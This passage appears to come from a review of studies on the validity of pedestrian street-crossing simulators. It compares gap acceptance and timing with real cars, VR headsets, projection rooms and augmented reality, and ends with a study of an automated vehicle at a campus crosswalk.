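A car 1.8 m wide and 4 seconds away at 30 km/h is 33 m from the pedestrian, spans about 3.1 degrees of their view and grows by 0.77 degrees per second. At 50 km/h, a car 4 seconds away is 56 m from the pedestrian, spans 1.9 degrees and grows by 0.46 degrees per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives about 4 seconds in both cases, but the faster car looks smaller and its image grows more slowly.

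A pedestrian who uses only part of this information will therefore let faster cars come closer in time. Suppose a pedestrian decides not to cross once the car spans 4 degrees, which happens at 26 m. The car is then 3.1 seconds away at 30 km/h but only 1.9 seconds away at 50 km/h. Judging by distance gives the same result, because a given car spans the same angle whenever it is 26 m away. If the pedestrian instead decides not to cross once the image grows by 1 degree per second, the margin varies less, from 3.5 seconds at 30 km/h to 2.7 at 50 km/h. Only a pedestrian who combines size and growth keeps the same margin at every speed.

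The equipment can affect which information people use. Feldstein's (2024) dissertation, *Design and Validation Techniques for Highly Immersive Simulator Systems*, reviews many experiments in which larger objects seemed to arrive sooner than smaller ones. All of them used screens that showed both eyes the same picture. When another team used real objects, the effect appeared if participants looked with one eye and vanished if they used both. Similarly, in a French experiment with real cars, speed affected people's estimates of arrival time only when the researchers narrowed participants' view or covered one eye.

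A coarse display could make people rely more on a car's distance because, as in the Delft simulations, it shows little of a distant car's growth. The headset in the Munich experiment, an Oculus Rift Development Kit 2, was about as coarse, with roughly 11 pixels per degree. A car 130 m away is about eight pixels wide at that resolution. It takes 1.8 seconds to grow by one pixel at 30 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 40 km/h. Few people would notice that difference, but the car's position along the kerb is much easier to see.

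### Stepping back from a real car and a virtual one

Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, tested 30 people aged 17 to 27 at the edge of a one-way street on a university campus in Garching, and in a virtual copy of it. The street had a single lane, 4.4 m wide. A car came round a corner 130 m away and approached from the right at a steady 30, 35 or 40 km/h. Participants started as if ready to cross and stepped back onto the pavement when they felt it was no longer safe to cross. Each person did this 15 times in each setting, five times at each speed.

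On the street, the participant's step back broke a light beam, which triggered a laser speed gun that measured the car's distance to within 0.1 m. The team had also used the gun to set the cars' cruise controls, because speedometers read a few per cent too high. In the headset, the computer recorded the car's position when the participant crossed an invisible plane in the same place. Participants wore headphones and a motion-capture suit, which gave them a virtual body.

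The method has practical advantages over the two-car gaps in Schneider and colleagues' car park. A single car can approach at a constant speed with no gap to control, and each trial gives an exact time instead of a yes or no. People also respond by moving, which Feldstein and Dyszak considered important because earlier research had found that people who say when they would cross choose differently from people who actually cross. But stepping back marks the first moment crossing feels unsafe. Feldstein and Dyszak assumed that this matches the last moment someone would set off, and recommended testing the assumption.

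On average, participants stepped back when the real car was 2.80 seconds away but waited until the virtual car was 2.06 seconds away, a significant difference of 0.74 seconds, or 26 per cent (p < 0.001). The 15 people who started in the headset did not differ significantly from the 15 who started on the street. With groups this small, the test could have missed a modest effect of order, but balancing the order keeps simple practice effects out of the average difference.

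On a street this narrow, a difference of three quarters of a second can determine whether a pedestrian clears the car. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of the lane takes up the strip from 1.3 to 3.1 m from the kerb. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s who set off at the last moment that felt safe on the real street would have covered 3.9 m in 2.80 seconds and just cleared the car. In the headset, the same person would have covered 2.9 m in 2.06 seconds and still been in front of it. Real pedestrians can hurry, so the participants would not necessarily have walked into a collision, but a researcher who used the headset figure as a safe minimum would be badly wrong.

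Feldstein and Dyszak compared their street result of 2.80 seconds with observations of 243 crossings on a busy road, where the average accepted gap was 3.29 seconds. Subtracting 0.58 seconds for the delay before people start walking leaves 2.71 seconds. The close agreement is partly luck, because the average gap people accept is normally longer than the shortest one they would accept, and the 0.58 seconds came from a different street.

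### Time on the street, distance in the headset

The difference between the street and headset results grew as the cars went faster. The table shows the car's average time to collision and distance when participants stepped back.

| Speed | Street, time | Headset, time | Street, distance | Headset, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.83 s | 2.32 s | 23.6 m | 19.3 m |
| 35 km/h | 2.80 s | 2.02 s | 27.2 m | 19.6 m |
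| 40 km/h | 2.80 s | 1.87 s | 31.1 m | 20.7 m |

On the street, participants stepped back at almost the same time to collision whatever the car's speed, so they must have allowed a faster car more distance. In the headset, they stepped back when the car was about 20 m away whatever its speed, which left them less time in front of faster cars. Times to collision were 18 per cent shorter in the headset than on the street at 30 km/h, and 33 per cent shorter at 40 km/h. No single correction, such as adding 0.7 seconds, would turn the headset times into street times.

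Feldstein and Dyszak concluded that people in the headset relied mainly on distance and largely ignored speed. This can be checked more closely with the formulas for image growth. If people give up on crossing when the car reaches a fixed distance, the time left should be inversely proportional to speed. If they give up at a fixed rate of image growth, it should be inversely proportional to the square root of speed. The next table shows what each rule predicts for the faster cars, starting from the 2.32 seconds at 30 km/h.

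| Speed | Measured in headset | Fixed distance | Fixed rate of growth | Fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km/h | 2.02 s | 1.99 s | 2.15 s | 2.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.87 s | 1.74 s | 2.01 s | 2.32 s |

The measured times rule out a fixed time, but at 40 km/h they lie halfway between the other two predictions. People may have reacted to how fast the car's image was growing, regardless of its size. Trials at 20 and 60 km/h would separate the two explanations better than speeds of 30 to 40 km/h, which are too close together.

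Feldstein and Dyszak suggest that the headset's low resolution made the car's approach hard to judge, especially from far away. This fits the calculation for a car at 130 m but explains the moment of decision less well. At 20 m the virtual car was more than 50 pixels wide and growing by about 25 pixels a second, which anyone could see. Low resolution could still explain the result if people decided early where the car would be too close, then waited for it to get there.

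People may also have felt less threatened in the headset, since a virtual car cannot hurt them, and so stepped back later. That alone should shorten the times by a similar proportion at every speed, but the shortfall nearly doubled between 30 and 40 km/h. Something else, such as poor judgement of speed, is needed to explain the pattern.

Errors in perceived distance do not explain the result either. People often underestimate distances in headsets, so the car should look closer and people who go by distance should step back sooner, but these participants stepped back later. If the headset shrinks all distances by the same proportion, it shrinks the apparent speed by that proportion too, so the apparent time to collision stays the same.

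The virtual eye height was 1.80 m for everyone, but participants' real eye height averaged about 1.67 m. The point where a car meets the road appears further below the horizon from a higher viewpoint, so someone who assumes their normal eye height would judge a car 20 m away to be about 18.6 m away. This too should have made people more cautious. The researchers found no relation between the height mismatch and the difference in times, but they compared only the sizes of the two differences, not their directions, so the test could not show whether a raised viewpoint makes people bolder or more careful.

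The results may not apply to other people or speeds. Feldstein and Dyszak cite research in which older pedestrians on real roads also relied mainly on distance. Older participants might therefore have shown the same pattern on the street and in the headset, which would have made the headset look more valid even though its picture was no better. Feldstein and Dyszak also cite observations on a real street suggesting that pedestrians misjudge very fast cars, so the street result might change at higher speeds.

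An older comparison also found that people behaved more boldly in a simulator, in this case one without a headset. In 2008, David Schwebel's team at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested a simulator made of three monitors and a kerb, where stepping down made a virtual figure cross the street at a fixed pace. The team considered the simulator valid partly because people's behaviour in it correlated with their behaviour at a real road. Feldstein obtained the raw data for 72 adults and compared the actual gaps they had crossed in, which averaged 14.7 seconds on the real road and 9.7 seconds in the simulator.

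A correlation shows only that people who are cautious in one setting tend to be cautious in the other. It would be just as strong if everyone accepted gaps 5 seconds shorter in the simulator. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, though, because gaps of nearly 15 seconds are far longer than anyone needs to cross and so partly reflect which gaps were available in the traffic. The real road was also busier, with 13.9 cars a minute compared with 12.0 in the simulator, and people could change their pace while crossing it.

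### Light cars and dark cars

A dark car and a light car took turns in the Munich trials, because a real car needed about a minute to return to its starting point. Feldstein and Peli analysed the effect of the cars' brightness in the journal *Perception*, also in 2020. Their paper lists the same numbers of men and women, the same ages and the same speeds as Feldstein and Dyszak's. The F value for the difference between street and headset, which measures the size of the difference relative to the scatter, is 63.23 in one paper and 63.22 in the other. The two papers' results almost certainly come from the same sessions, so the second does not independently confirm that people step back later in a headset.

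On the street, participants stepped back when the dark car was 2.9 seconds away and the light car 2.7 seconds away. In the headset, they stepped back at 2.1 and 2.0 seconds. They let the light car come slightly closer in both cases, and the effect of brightness did not differ significantly between the settings (p = 0.88). The headset therefore had relative validity for brightness, since it showed which car people treat with more caution, but not absolute validity, since people stepped back more than 0.7 seconds later than on the street.

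With the same headset and participants, the results for speed lacked even relative validity. In the headset, people seemed to accept shorter times from faster cars, but on the street there was no such effect between 30 and 40 km/h.

The evidence on brightness has two weaknesses. The first is that the real cars were a black BMW 3 Series and a grey Mercedes E-Class, so people might have reacted to the model instead of the colour. This is less likely because the virtual cars were a black and a white version of the same BMW. The second is that the cars in the headset alternated and each speed came up five times, so no speed could be split evenly between them. People in the headset stepped back later in front of faster cars, so even the most balanced split could produce a difference of up to 0.07 seconds between light and dark, a large part of the 0.1 seconds measured. On the street, speed made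 no difference to when people stepped back, so an uneven split cannot explain the effect there.

Contrast is the most likely reason for the effect. In daylight, a light car stands out less against a bright background, and objects with low contrast tend to look slower or further away. In *The effect of contrast on pedestrians' perception of vehicle speed*, Sudkamp and Souto (2023) reduced the contrast of the whole view evenly in a simulated street and found that cars seemed slower. Another possibility is that people find black more threatening. The Munich experiment cannot separate the two explanations because nobody measured the brightness of the cars or the background.

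If contrast is the reason, it may also help explain the difference between street and headset. Headset screens of that time could not show true black or match the contrast of a sunny street. The lower contrast could make every virtual car look slower, so people would let them all come closer. A team could test this by repeating the headset trials with the contrast turned down further and checking whether people step back even later.

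### An experiment that points the other way

A team at Virginia Tech also compared a single real car with a virtual one, but the reported results do not fit those from Munich, where people in the headset behaved as if they had more time than they did. According to Schneider and colleagues, the team's 2018 conference paper found that willingness to cross was 26.5 per cent on a test track and lower in VR, and that people judged the virtual car to be faster. A car 40 m away travelling at 40 km/h will arrive in 3.6 seconds. If it seems to be travelling at 48 km/h, it will seem to arrive in 3.0 seconds, and people should be less willing to cross.

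Later papers give conflicting accounts of the Virginia Tech findings. *Towards Perception‐Oriented Digital Participation in Urban Planning* (Berkemeier, Hoffmann and Bullinger, 2026) cites the 2018 paper as one of eight sources for the statement that people systematically underestimate vehicle speed in virtual environments. Schneider and colleagues report the opposite, and anyone correcting for the error would need to know its direction.

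The team's later report, *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* (Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues, 2020), is more cautious about crossing. In matching real and virtual places, participants said whether they would cross, estimated the car's speed and distance, and rated how safe and risky crossing would be. Only speed estimates and presence scores differed significantly between the settings. These results are compatible with a lower willingness to cross in VR, since a non-significant difference does not show that people were equally willing in both places.

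Bhagavathula and colleagues concluded that VR can be used to evaluate pedestrian safety at vehicle speeds of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less. All of the Munich trials were within that range, yet people there stepped back with up to a third less time to collision in the headset than in daylight. The conclusion may hold for safety ratings and yes-or-no answers, but the Munich data contradict it for the shortest time to collision that people accept.

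The two teams set different tasks, since a yes-or-no answer shows which side of a person's limit a situation falls on, while stepping back shows where that limit is. Estimating a speed in figures is also different from reacting to a car, and people are poor at it. Speed estimates can be similar in a headset while decisions differ, as happened with animated VR in Delft. Hesitation might also reconcile the results, since an unsure person could be slower both to agree to cross and to step back.

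### Speed judgements in newer headsets

Headsets have become sharper since the Munich experiment. Postuma, de Haan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, used an HTC Vive Pro Eye, which has about 16 pixels per degree compared with 11 in Munich, so a car 33 m away is about 50 pixels wide instead of 33. This is still much coarser than what a person with normal eyesight sees on a real street.

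The experiment compared people who had lost half their field of vision after a brain injury, people with normal sight and people with a simulated loss. All 54 walked across a virtual two-lane road, with cars coming from both sides at 30 or 50 km/h. Postuma and colleagues note that people with normal sight seem to choose more unsafe gaps in VR than in real life, especially when the cars are faster, and suggest that these pedestrians have difficulty detecting a virtual car's speed. The experiment did not include a real street, so they could not test whether the sharper headset reduced the problem.

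Rehm, Gröne and colleagues (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, had people experience overtaking in two car simulators that were identical except that one used a headset and the other monitors. Perceived speed differed between the two, and in a talk on this work, Rehm (2025) reported that people judged speed better with the headset. This is encouraging for headsets, but it may not apply to pedestrians at the kerb, who stand still and have to judge speed from one small, growing image, while people who are overtaking see the whole scene stream past them.

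Learning to judge an object's arrival from the growth of its image may not be enough to improve crossing decisions. Sato and Higuchi (2025), in *Enhancing collision prediction in older adults via perceptual training in virtual reality*, trained 20 people with an average age of 71. Ten of them spent an hour watching a yellow cylinder approach against a black background, and pressed a button when they thought it was 1, 3 or 5 seconds away. Their only cue was the growth of its image, and the headset showed them their error after each attempt. The other ten practised chasing a moving target with a joystick.

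The group that watched the cylinder improved more at predicting whether they could catch the moving target. But they did not become significantly better at noticing when an object started to approach, or at picking the one gap in a line of virtual cars that was long enough to cross at their own walking speed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Choosing a gap also requires knowing how long it takes to cross, which the training did not teach.

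A more direct approach is to measure how much weight people give to each kind of information. *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration*, published in December 2025, uses a simulated car that approaches a pedestrian at the kerb and then disappears. Participants estimate when it would have reached them, and the researchers calculate how much the answers depend on reliable information about arrival time and how much on simpler rules of thumb. The same analysis could show whether people switch from relying on time to relying on distance when they put on a headset. This would require matching trials with real cars, in which glasses that turn opaque on command could hide the car mid-approach.

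## A test track, a projection room and a headset compared

The headset's coarse picture may have caused some of the late decisions in the Munich experiment. A projection room might bring out more natural behaviour because people can see their own bodies. Schneider and colleagues tested this in the car-park experiment by giving the same task to three separate groups, one in front of the real cars, one in the projection room and one in a headset.

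### Three groups and one step forward

Each group had 15 men and 15 women aged 20 to 35. Participants stepped forward if they would have crossed between the two cars. Both simulators showed a copy of the car park, with cars of the same model and colour as the real ones. The headset was an HTC Vive Pro, released in 2018, with a wireless link. Trackers on the wearer's feet and belt controlled a virtual body. The projection room showed both eyes the same picture and had no screen on the floor.

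The table shows the share of gaps each group accepted, averaged over speeds of 30 and 50 km/h. The last row shows how many of the accepted crossings would have ended in a collision at the participant's average walking speed.

| | Test track | Projection room | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gaps | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| 2-second gaps | 7% | 14% | 2% |
| 3-second gaps | 47% | 44% | 23% |
| 4-second gaps | 85% | 73% | 63% |
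| 5-second gaps | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Accepted crossings that were unsafe | 3.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% |

People in the projection room accepted gaps at an overall rate within 3 percentage points of that on the track, partly because two differences cancelled out. They accepted twice as many 2-second gaps as people on the track, but fewer 4-second gaps. In the headset, people accepted fewer gaps than on the track at every length from 2 seconds upwards, and only half as many at 3 seconds.

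Participants in the projection room also made the most unsafe crossings, 31 out of about 270. They accepted gaps of 1 or 2 seconds only 19 times, so at least 12 of the unsafe crossings were in gaps of 3 seconds or more, which were long enough for most people if they started promptly. The headset group made only six unsafe crossings, mostly because they rejected short gaps.

In a questionnaire after the trials, people on the track rated their decisions as safer, and a collision as less likely, than people in either simulator did. The calculated margins were safer on the track than in the projection room, but not safer than with the headset. The track group also tended to say they would take more risks on an ordinary road, while the simulator groups tended to say they would be more careful. If the groups were similar, both predictions are unlikely to be right, because the track group already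 accepted the most gaps and these changes would widen the difference. Participants' views on how realistically they behaved are therefore weak evidence of validity.

### Setting off before or after the first car has passed

People on the track usually stepped forward before the first car had completely passed. On average, they started 0.36 seconds before the rear of the car had passed at 30 km/h and 0.17 seconds before at 50 km/h, according to *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators* (Maruhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the track data. In both simulators, people typically started at about the moment the rear passed at 30 km/h, and after it had passed at 50 km/h.

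Schneider and colleagues estimated that people started 0.32 to 0.63 seconds later in the projection room than on the track, and 0.35 to 0.46 seconds later in the headset, depending on the speed and the gap. The delay is clear for gaps of 3 seconds or more but less certain for shorter gaps, because few people accepted them. The 98-millisecond correction for tracking the head instead of the leg is much too small to have caused the delay.

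People started later at the higher speed in all three settings, but this may be because of how start times were measured, not because speed made them hesitate. They are counted from when the rear of the car passes. A car 4.5 m long takes 0.54 seconds to pass a fixed point at 30 km/h and 0.32 seconds at 50 km/h, so someone who always sets off as the front bumper passes would be recorded as starting 0.22 seconds later at the higher speed. This is close to the 0.19-second difference on the track. Pedestrians may time their step by the front or middle of the car.

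In the projection room, people started almost 0.1 seconds later for each extra second of gap, which hardly happened in the other settings. The missing floor screen may be involved, because participants could not see a car directly in front of them. It would be sensible to wait until the car reappeared on the other side, and a longer gap would make starting seem less urgent. But people on the track and in the headset did not use the extra time in longer gaps to wait. The vanishing car also cannot explain why simulators delay people in general, since the headset group saw the car throughout and started almost as late.

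### Are people in simulators more sensitive to speed?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people were more sensitive to the speed of the cars in both simulators than on the track, and the raw figures support this. When the speed rose from 30 to 50 km/h, the share of gaps accepted rose from 47 to 48 per cent on the track, from 41 to 49 per cent in the projection room, and from 33 to 39 per cent in the headset. The figures also fit the idea from the earlier Munich experiment that people in simulators judge by distance.

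The statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The effect of speed on acceptance was significant in the room (p = 0.020) and the headset (p = 0.037) but not on the track (p = 0.103). This difference in significance does not show that the effects themselves differ, because the estimate from the track group may just be less precise. The estimated effects, in the units of the statistical model, were as follows.

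| Setting | Effect of speed on acceptance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Test track | 2.0 | −0.4 to 4.6 |
| Projection room | 3.0 | 0.6 to 5.7 |
| Headset | 3.1 | 0.3 to 6.1 |

The intervals mostly overlap, so the data are compatible with a similar effect in all three settings, but also with a much larger effect in the simulators. These estimates can't be converted directly into the percentages above because, in the model, the effect of speed can vary with the length of the gap.

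The evidence is better for the safety margin (post-encroachment time), because the effect of speed on it depended on the setting. Faster cars reduced the margin significantly in both simulators but not on the track, and the estimated reduction was more than twice as large in the simulators. However, the calculation assumed a fixed walking time, so any extra loss of margin must come mainly from later starts, and speed had fairly similar estimated effects on starting time (0.24 on the track, 0.31 in the room and 0.32 in the headset).

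If the greater sensitivity is real, low resolution could explain it. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a simulator in which people can judge cars accurately only within 100 m. Those people would have 12 seconds to watch a car approaching at 30 km/h but only 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h. On a clear day, people on the track could watch both cars for longer.

A simulator can also match the road by accident. At 50 km/h, people accepted 49 per cent of gaps in the projection room and 48 per cent on the track, so an experiment at that speed alone would have made the room look valid. At 30 km/h the difference was 6 percentage points. Schneider and colleagues warn that people on a track may accept a gap because they judge speed and distance correctly, while people in a simulator may accept the same gap because they underestimate both.

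### Hesitation as an explanation

The headset made people look more cautious in this experiment but bolder in Feldstein and Dyszak's, where people stepped back from a virtual car later than from a real one. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality may be slower to decide, whether to go or to stay.

Slower decisions in a headset could make pedestrians look reckless in one task and cautious in another. Suppose a pedestrian needs an extra half second to decide. In Feldstein and Dyszak's task, the car keeps approaching during the delay, so someone who would step back from a real car 2.8 seconds away steps back from a virtual one 2.3 seconds away, which looks reckless. In the two-car task, the delay uses up part of the gap, so the pedestrian steps forward later or decides that too little time remains, which looks cautious.

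A rough calculation can test whether the headset group's later start could explain its lower acceptance of gaps. The headset group started about 0.4 seconds later than the track group, so a 4-second gap left them about as much time as a 3.6-second gap left the track group. The track group accepted 47 per cent of 3-second gaps and 85 per cent of 4-second gaps, and a straight line between those points gives 70 per cent at 3.6 seconds. The next table shows the same calculation for the other gaps.

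| Gap | Predicted from a 0.4-second delay | Headset group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 31% | 23% |
| 4 seconds | 70% | 63% |
| 5 seconds | 94% | 93% |

Over all five gap lengths, the delay alone would lower the acceptance rate from the track group's 47.5 per cent to about 40 per cent. The headset group accepted 36 per cent, so the delay would account for roughly two thirds of the difference between the two groups. It does not explain the results from the projection room, where people started at least as late as those in the headset but accepted 44 per cent of 3-second gaps, almost as many as on the track. They seem not to have allowed for their late start when choosing gaps, which would also explain why so many of their crossings were unsafe.

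Hesitation does not fully explain Feldstein and Dyszak's results either. A constant delay should make people step back later by the same amount at every speed, but the difference between street and headset grew from 0.51 seconds at 30 km/h to 0.93 seconds at 40 km/h. In the two-car task, the headset group's delay for a 3-second gap was about the same at 30 km/h (0.40 seconds) as at 50 km/h (0.39 seconds). Hesitation might account for about half a second of the difference in the earlier experiment, and the rest might come from people judging by distance instead of time.

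Participants' own accounts support the idea only in part. Compared with the track group, the headset group reported needing more time than usual and being more cautious. The projection room group did not report this, although they started just as late. Schneider and colleagues also mention that the difference may come from the track, because real cars could make people more alert and therefore quicker. Neither team ran the most direct test of hesitation, which would have the same people do both tasks, stepping forward and stepping back, in the same headset and in front of real cars.

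### Virtual cars in a real car park

Each setting had different participants, and the simulators were in France while the track was in Germany. Schneider and colleagues think national habits are unlikely to explain the results, because the few available comparisons suggest that Germans are, if anything, more patient than the French. More patient people should have accepted fewer gaps, but the German track group accepted the most. The difference in country does not affect the comparison between the projection room and the headset, because both were at the same site near Paris.

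Another experiment in Maruhn's thesis offers a better check, because it took place in the same German car park as the trials with real cars. Thirteen people stood at the kerb wearing an augmented reality headset, which showed live video of the car park from two cameras on its front, with computer-generated cars added. Both sets of trials took place in June 2019 and used the same speeds, gaps and step forward.

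People wearing the headset accepted 31 per cent of the gaps, compared with 47.5 per cent in front of real cars. They started an average of 0.20 seconds after the first car had passed at 30 km/h and 0.48 seconds after it at 50 km/h. The statistical model estimated the delay at 0.65 seconds, about as long as the longest in the projection room. The country was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain this delay.

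An artificial street is also an unlikely cause, because the street in this experiment was real. Participants said they felt they were in a real place but that the cars seemed to belong to a virtual one. The cause could therefore be the cars or the equipment. The camera picture was 720 lines high and covered 54 degrees vertically, or about 13 pixels per degree, so a car 1.8 m wide was about 4 pixels across at its starting point, 320 m away. The cameras also narrowed the view and were expected to delay it by 30 to 45 milliseconds.

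Lining up the virtual cars with the real road was difficult too. The team did it by hand, placing the headset on a wooden board beside the street. An error of one degree would have put a car 5.6 m to the side at 320 m, more than the width of the lane, and 0.9 m at 50 m. A car that seemed to drift across the road as it approached might well make people wait. With only 13 participants, the size of the delay is also uncertain.

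One more condition, in which people watched real cars through the same camera headset, would show whether the display or the virtual cars caused the delay. If people still started late, the display would be the cause. If they started as early as people without a headset, the delay would more likely come from the virtual cars, either because of how they looked or because people knew that no real car was there.

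### A cardboard viewer in the laboratory and at home

Resolution could explain the delay if cheaper equipment made the delay worse. Maruhn (2021), in *VR Pedestrian Simulator Studies at Home*, gave 60 people a Google Cardboard, a folding holder with two lenses that turns a phone into a simple headset. Thirty used it in a university laboratory and the other 30 used it at home, unsupervised. The phone could track head turns but not steps, so people pressed a button when they would have set off. Each person did ten trials instead of twenty, to limit discomfort.

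Maruhn compared the results with each participant's first ten trials in the earlier experiments. Start times are again measured from the moment the first car had passed.

| Setting | Participants | Gaps accepted | Average start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | 30 | 48% | −0.27 s |
| Projection room | 30 | 43% | 0.35 s |
| Cardboard at home | 30 | 42% | 0.34 s |
| Cardboard in the laboratory | 30 | 39% | 0.24 s |
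| Headset | 30 | 34% | 0.16 s |
| Augmented reality | 13 | 28% | 0.38 s |

People started later in all five simulations than on the track, by about 0.4 to 0.65 seconds on average. The Cardboard did no worse than the far more expensive equipment, even though its lowest frame rate in each trial averaged only 26 frames per second in the laboratory and 32 at home, and the picture tended to stutter just as the cars went past. Cardboard users pressed a button, which probably takes less time than stepping forward, so their delay may be somewhat larger than measured. These results suggest that a sharper display alone would not remove the delay, although they cannot rule out that all the displays were too coarse.

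Maruhn also tested whether the laboratory and home results were equivalent by estimating a range of plausible values for each difference. For a 3-second gap at 30 km/h, people at home could have been anywhere from 8 percentage points less likely to cross to 21 points more likely. Maruhn had decided to treat differences of up to 1.8 points as negligible, so the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence. With 30 people in each group, no plausible result could have shown equivalence within such a narrow margin. Maruhn also based the margin on how much participants varied, not on how large a difference would matter on a road.

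The data from home were messier. Maruhn excluded 19 starting times because people pressed the button more than halfway through the gap, compared with two in the laboratory. Some may have misunderstood the task or been distracted, and no experimenter was present. Excluding the latest presses also lowers the average, so the home average of 0.34 seconds depends partly on this rule. One person at home accepted every gap, including those of 1 second.

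Recruitment was also difficult. Most of the first people to take a Cardboard home, who were recruited anonymously on campus, never sent any data, so Maruhn turned to the wider social circle of staff and students and reminded participants after a week. Home participants rated their crossing decisions as closer to their everyday behaviour than laboratory participants did. Both groups rated their own data at about 97 out of 100. Feeling at ease at home may have made the task seem more natural without making the answers more accurate.

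Maruhn's thesis concludes that none of these simulators has absolute validity. The evidence for relative validity depends on the effect being studied. People crossed more often when gaps were longer in every setting, so a simulator can show that effect. The thesis is generally favourable and says that real-world effects also appear in virtual reality, whereas the home study notes that the speed results cast doubt even on relative validity. The more cautious reading fits the evidence better, at least for speed, because speed had little visible effect on gap acceptance on the track and might have a larger one in the simulators.

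None of the virtual cars in these experiments responded to the pedestrian. In *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation*, one person drives a virtual car and another crosses in front of it in the same virtual street. The researchers compared pairs of participants with road users observed at similar places in the same British city. They found similar non-verbal communication in both, which they consider good relative validity. The comparison supports using the method to study how people signal to each other, but it is less useful for checking times to a fraction of a second, because the people on the street were not doing the same task under the same conditions.

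### When people really walk, the headset makes them bolder

The experiments in which people walked across the virtual road contradict Schneider and colleagues on headsets and projection rooms. At the University of Iowa, Mallaro, Rahimian, O'Neal and colleagues (2017, *A comparison of head-mounted displays vs. large-screen displays*) had people cross a one-lane road with continuous traffic at 37 km/h, either in an HTC Vive headset or in a projection room. The headset group accepted slightly shorter gaps, averaging 4.44 seconds compared with 4.63 in the room. They also timed their entry more precisely and tended to walk faster, which left them with a somewhat larger safety margin.

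The French and German team behind the car-park experiment found a similar difference in acceptance when people walked. According to *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, the final project report from the German Research Foundation (DFG), which partly funded the work, 90 people in three age groups crossed a two-lane road in both the headset and the projection room. The cars drove at 40 or 60 km/h with gaps of 1 to 5 seconds. In the headset, people accepted more gaps and started earlier, but had shorter safety margins and more collisions because they accepted more of the short gaps. The differences were largest among 12-year-olds.

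*Analysis of Street-Crossing Behavior* (Pala, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) reports results for younger and older adults, and *Is the street-crossing behavior with a head-mounted display different* (2021), by the same group, reports results for young adults and children. Older adults crossed more riskily than younger ones in both simulators, and both groups took more risks when the cars were faster. Children crossed more riskily than young adults, especially in the headset. The two papers appear to draw on the same 90 people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

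The headset may have contributed to the children's results. Maruhn notes that many headsets do not fit small heads, and that the lenses often cannot be moved close enough together for children's eyes. A blurred or uncomfortable picture could lead to poor decisions that have little to do with how children behave on a road. Children and young adults felt more simulator sickness in the headset than in the projection room, but they also reported a stronger sense of presence and took more risks.

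The most obvious difference between these experiments and the one in the car park is the task. People who walk can hurry, and they find out whether they would have been hit. Schneider and colleagues also suggest that headset users may have been unsure of the room around them and avoided fast movements, even without a cable. That might make someone reluctant to step into a small gap, but it should affect people who have to walk the whole way at least as much, and they were bolder.

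Qi and Menozzi tested the effect of walking in virtual reality. When people did not physically cross, the shortest gap they seemed to accept was significantly shorter and they reported less stress. If this also holds with real cars, the acceptance rates from the car park are probably too high even on the track, because nobody had to cross in front of the second car. But if not walking raised acceptance rates equally in the headset and the projection room, it would not reverse their order. Walking must therefore matter more in one device than in the other, and nobody tested why in these experiments.

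The studies also differed in the number of lanes, the speed of the cars and the experimental design. Pala and colleagues tested the same people in both simulators, whereas Schneider and colleagues and Mallaro and colleagues used separate groups. The earlier experiments used headsets released in 2016 or 2018. Newer, sharper models might narrow or widen the difference.

Only the car-park experiment included real cars, so it alone can show which device is closer to reality, and only for people taking a single step. For that task, the projection room came closer on the overall number of gaps accepted, and the headset came closer on the share of unsafe crossings. The two devices also gave different results in the walking experiments, but without a real road for comparison, researchers cannot tell whether the headset makes people too bold or the projection room makes them too careful.

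## An automated vehicle at a real crosswalk and at its virtual copy

The teams that had people walk across a virtual road had no real road for comparison, and the people who faced real cars near Munich took only one step. For *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) at the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, had 18 volunteers walk across the lane of a self-driving car, both at a campus crosswalk and at a copy of it in a headset. The car gave way in every trial in which they crossed, so the experiment measured how soon people trust that a car is stopping, not which gaps in traffic they will risk. The researchers call the difference between behaviour in VR and on the street the behavioural gap.

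### The car and its light

The participants were 12 men and six women aged 24 to 62. Half had never worn a headset and a third had tried one once. Each stood with their back to the road until the car was about 40 m away, when a researcher told them to turn round and walk to the crosswalk. Parked cars and plants hid the road to the left, so participants had to take two or three steps before they could see what was coming.

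The car approached at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and braked at a constant 0.9 or 1.8 m/s². The distance it needed follows from

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

This gives a stopping distance of 38.6 m and a stopping time of 9.3 seconds for the gentler braking, and 19.3 m and 4.6 seconds for the harder. The researchers call the harder braking aggressive, but an emergency stop on a dry road reaches a deceleration of about 8 m/s². They kept both manoeuvres mild for safety.

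A strip of lights on the front bumper served as the external display. It stayed dark in two of the four trials. In the other two it shone red as the car approached and turned green once the car had covered 30 per cent of its braking distance. By then the car had been braking for about 1.5 seconds in the gentler manoeuvre, or 0.8 seconds in the harder one, and had slowed to 25 km/h, so an attentive pedestrian could already have seen that it was slowing.

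Each person first watched the car drive past once without stopping, then did these four trials in random order. The researchers did not tell them that the car would stop in all four, but some people had probably guessed by the third or fourth.

The team built the virtual crosswalk in CARLA, a driving simulator for developing automated vehicles. Participants wore a Meta Quest 2 headset and a motion-capture suit, which gave them a virtual body, and walked in an 8 by 3 m space. Because the computer was also simulating the car's sensors, it drew only 15 to 20 frames per second, far fewer than the headset can show. At 30 km/h, the car jumped forward about half a metre between frames, which may have made it harder to see it slowing down.

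### Who sat in the real car, and which setting came first

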